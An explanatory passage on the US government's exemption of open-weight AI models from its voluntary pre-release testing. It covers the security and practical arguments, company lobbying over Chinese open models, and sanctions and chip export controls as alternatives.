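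The Trump administration has so far left open models out of its voluntary testing process. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that officials told American companies this at a closed meeting on 4 August 2026. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, reported that the process also excluded American open models, but that the government might review open models later if their abilities improved sharply. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the framework's secrecy leaves it unclear which models it covers.

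The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds alone, because a test before release is most valuable when the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards. It is easier to defend on practical grounds, because the US government can't make a Chinese company submit a model, and while open models trail closed ones, testing the closed ones gives the government some warning of what open models will later be able to do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that open models are good for AI's development and security.

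Companies on both sides have money at stake. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter against regulating open weights. But The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models. Those models are cheaper competitors to the two companies' own products. According to the same report, the White House preferred banning specific models to a blanket ban.

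Officials have also considered putting Chinese AI companies on a sanctions list and imposing security requirements and liability on American companies that host their models. Zhou reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not added the Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate because developers need them before they have any weights to publish. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot AI of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips.

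A ban on using Chinese models would mainly affect companies that obey American law. It might protect them from hidden flaws in the models, but a ransomware group abroad could still download the weights and use them against an American hospital.
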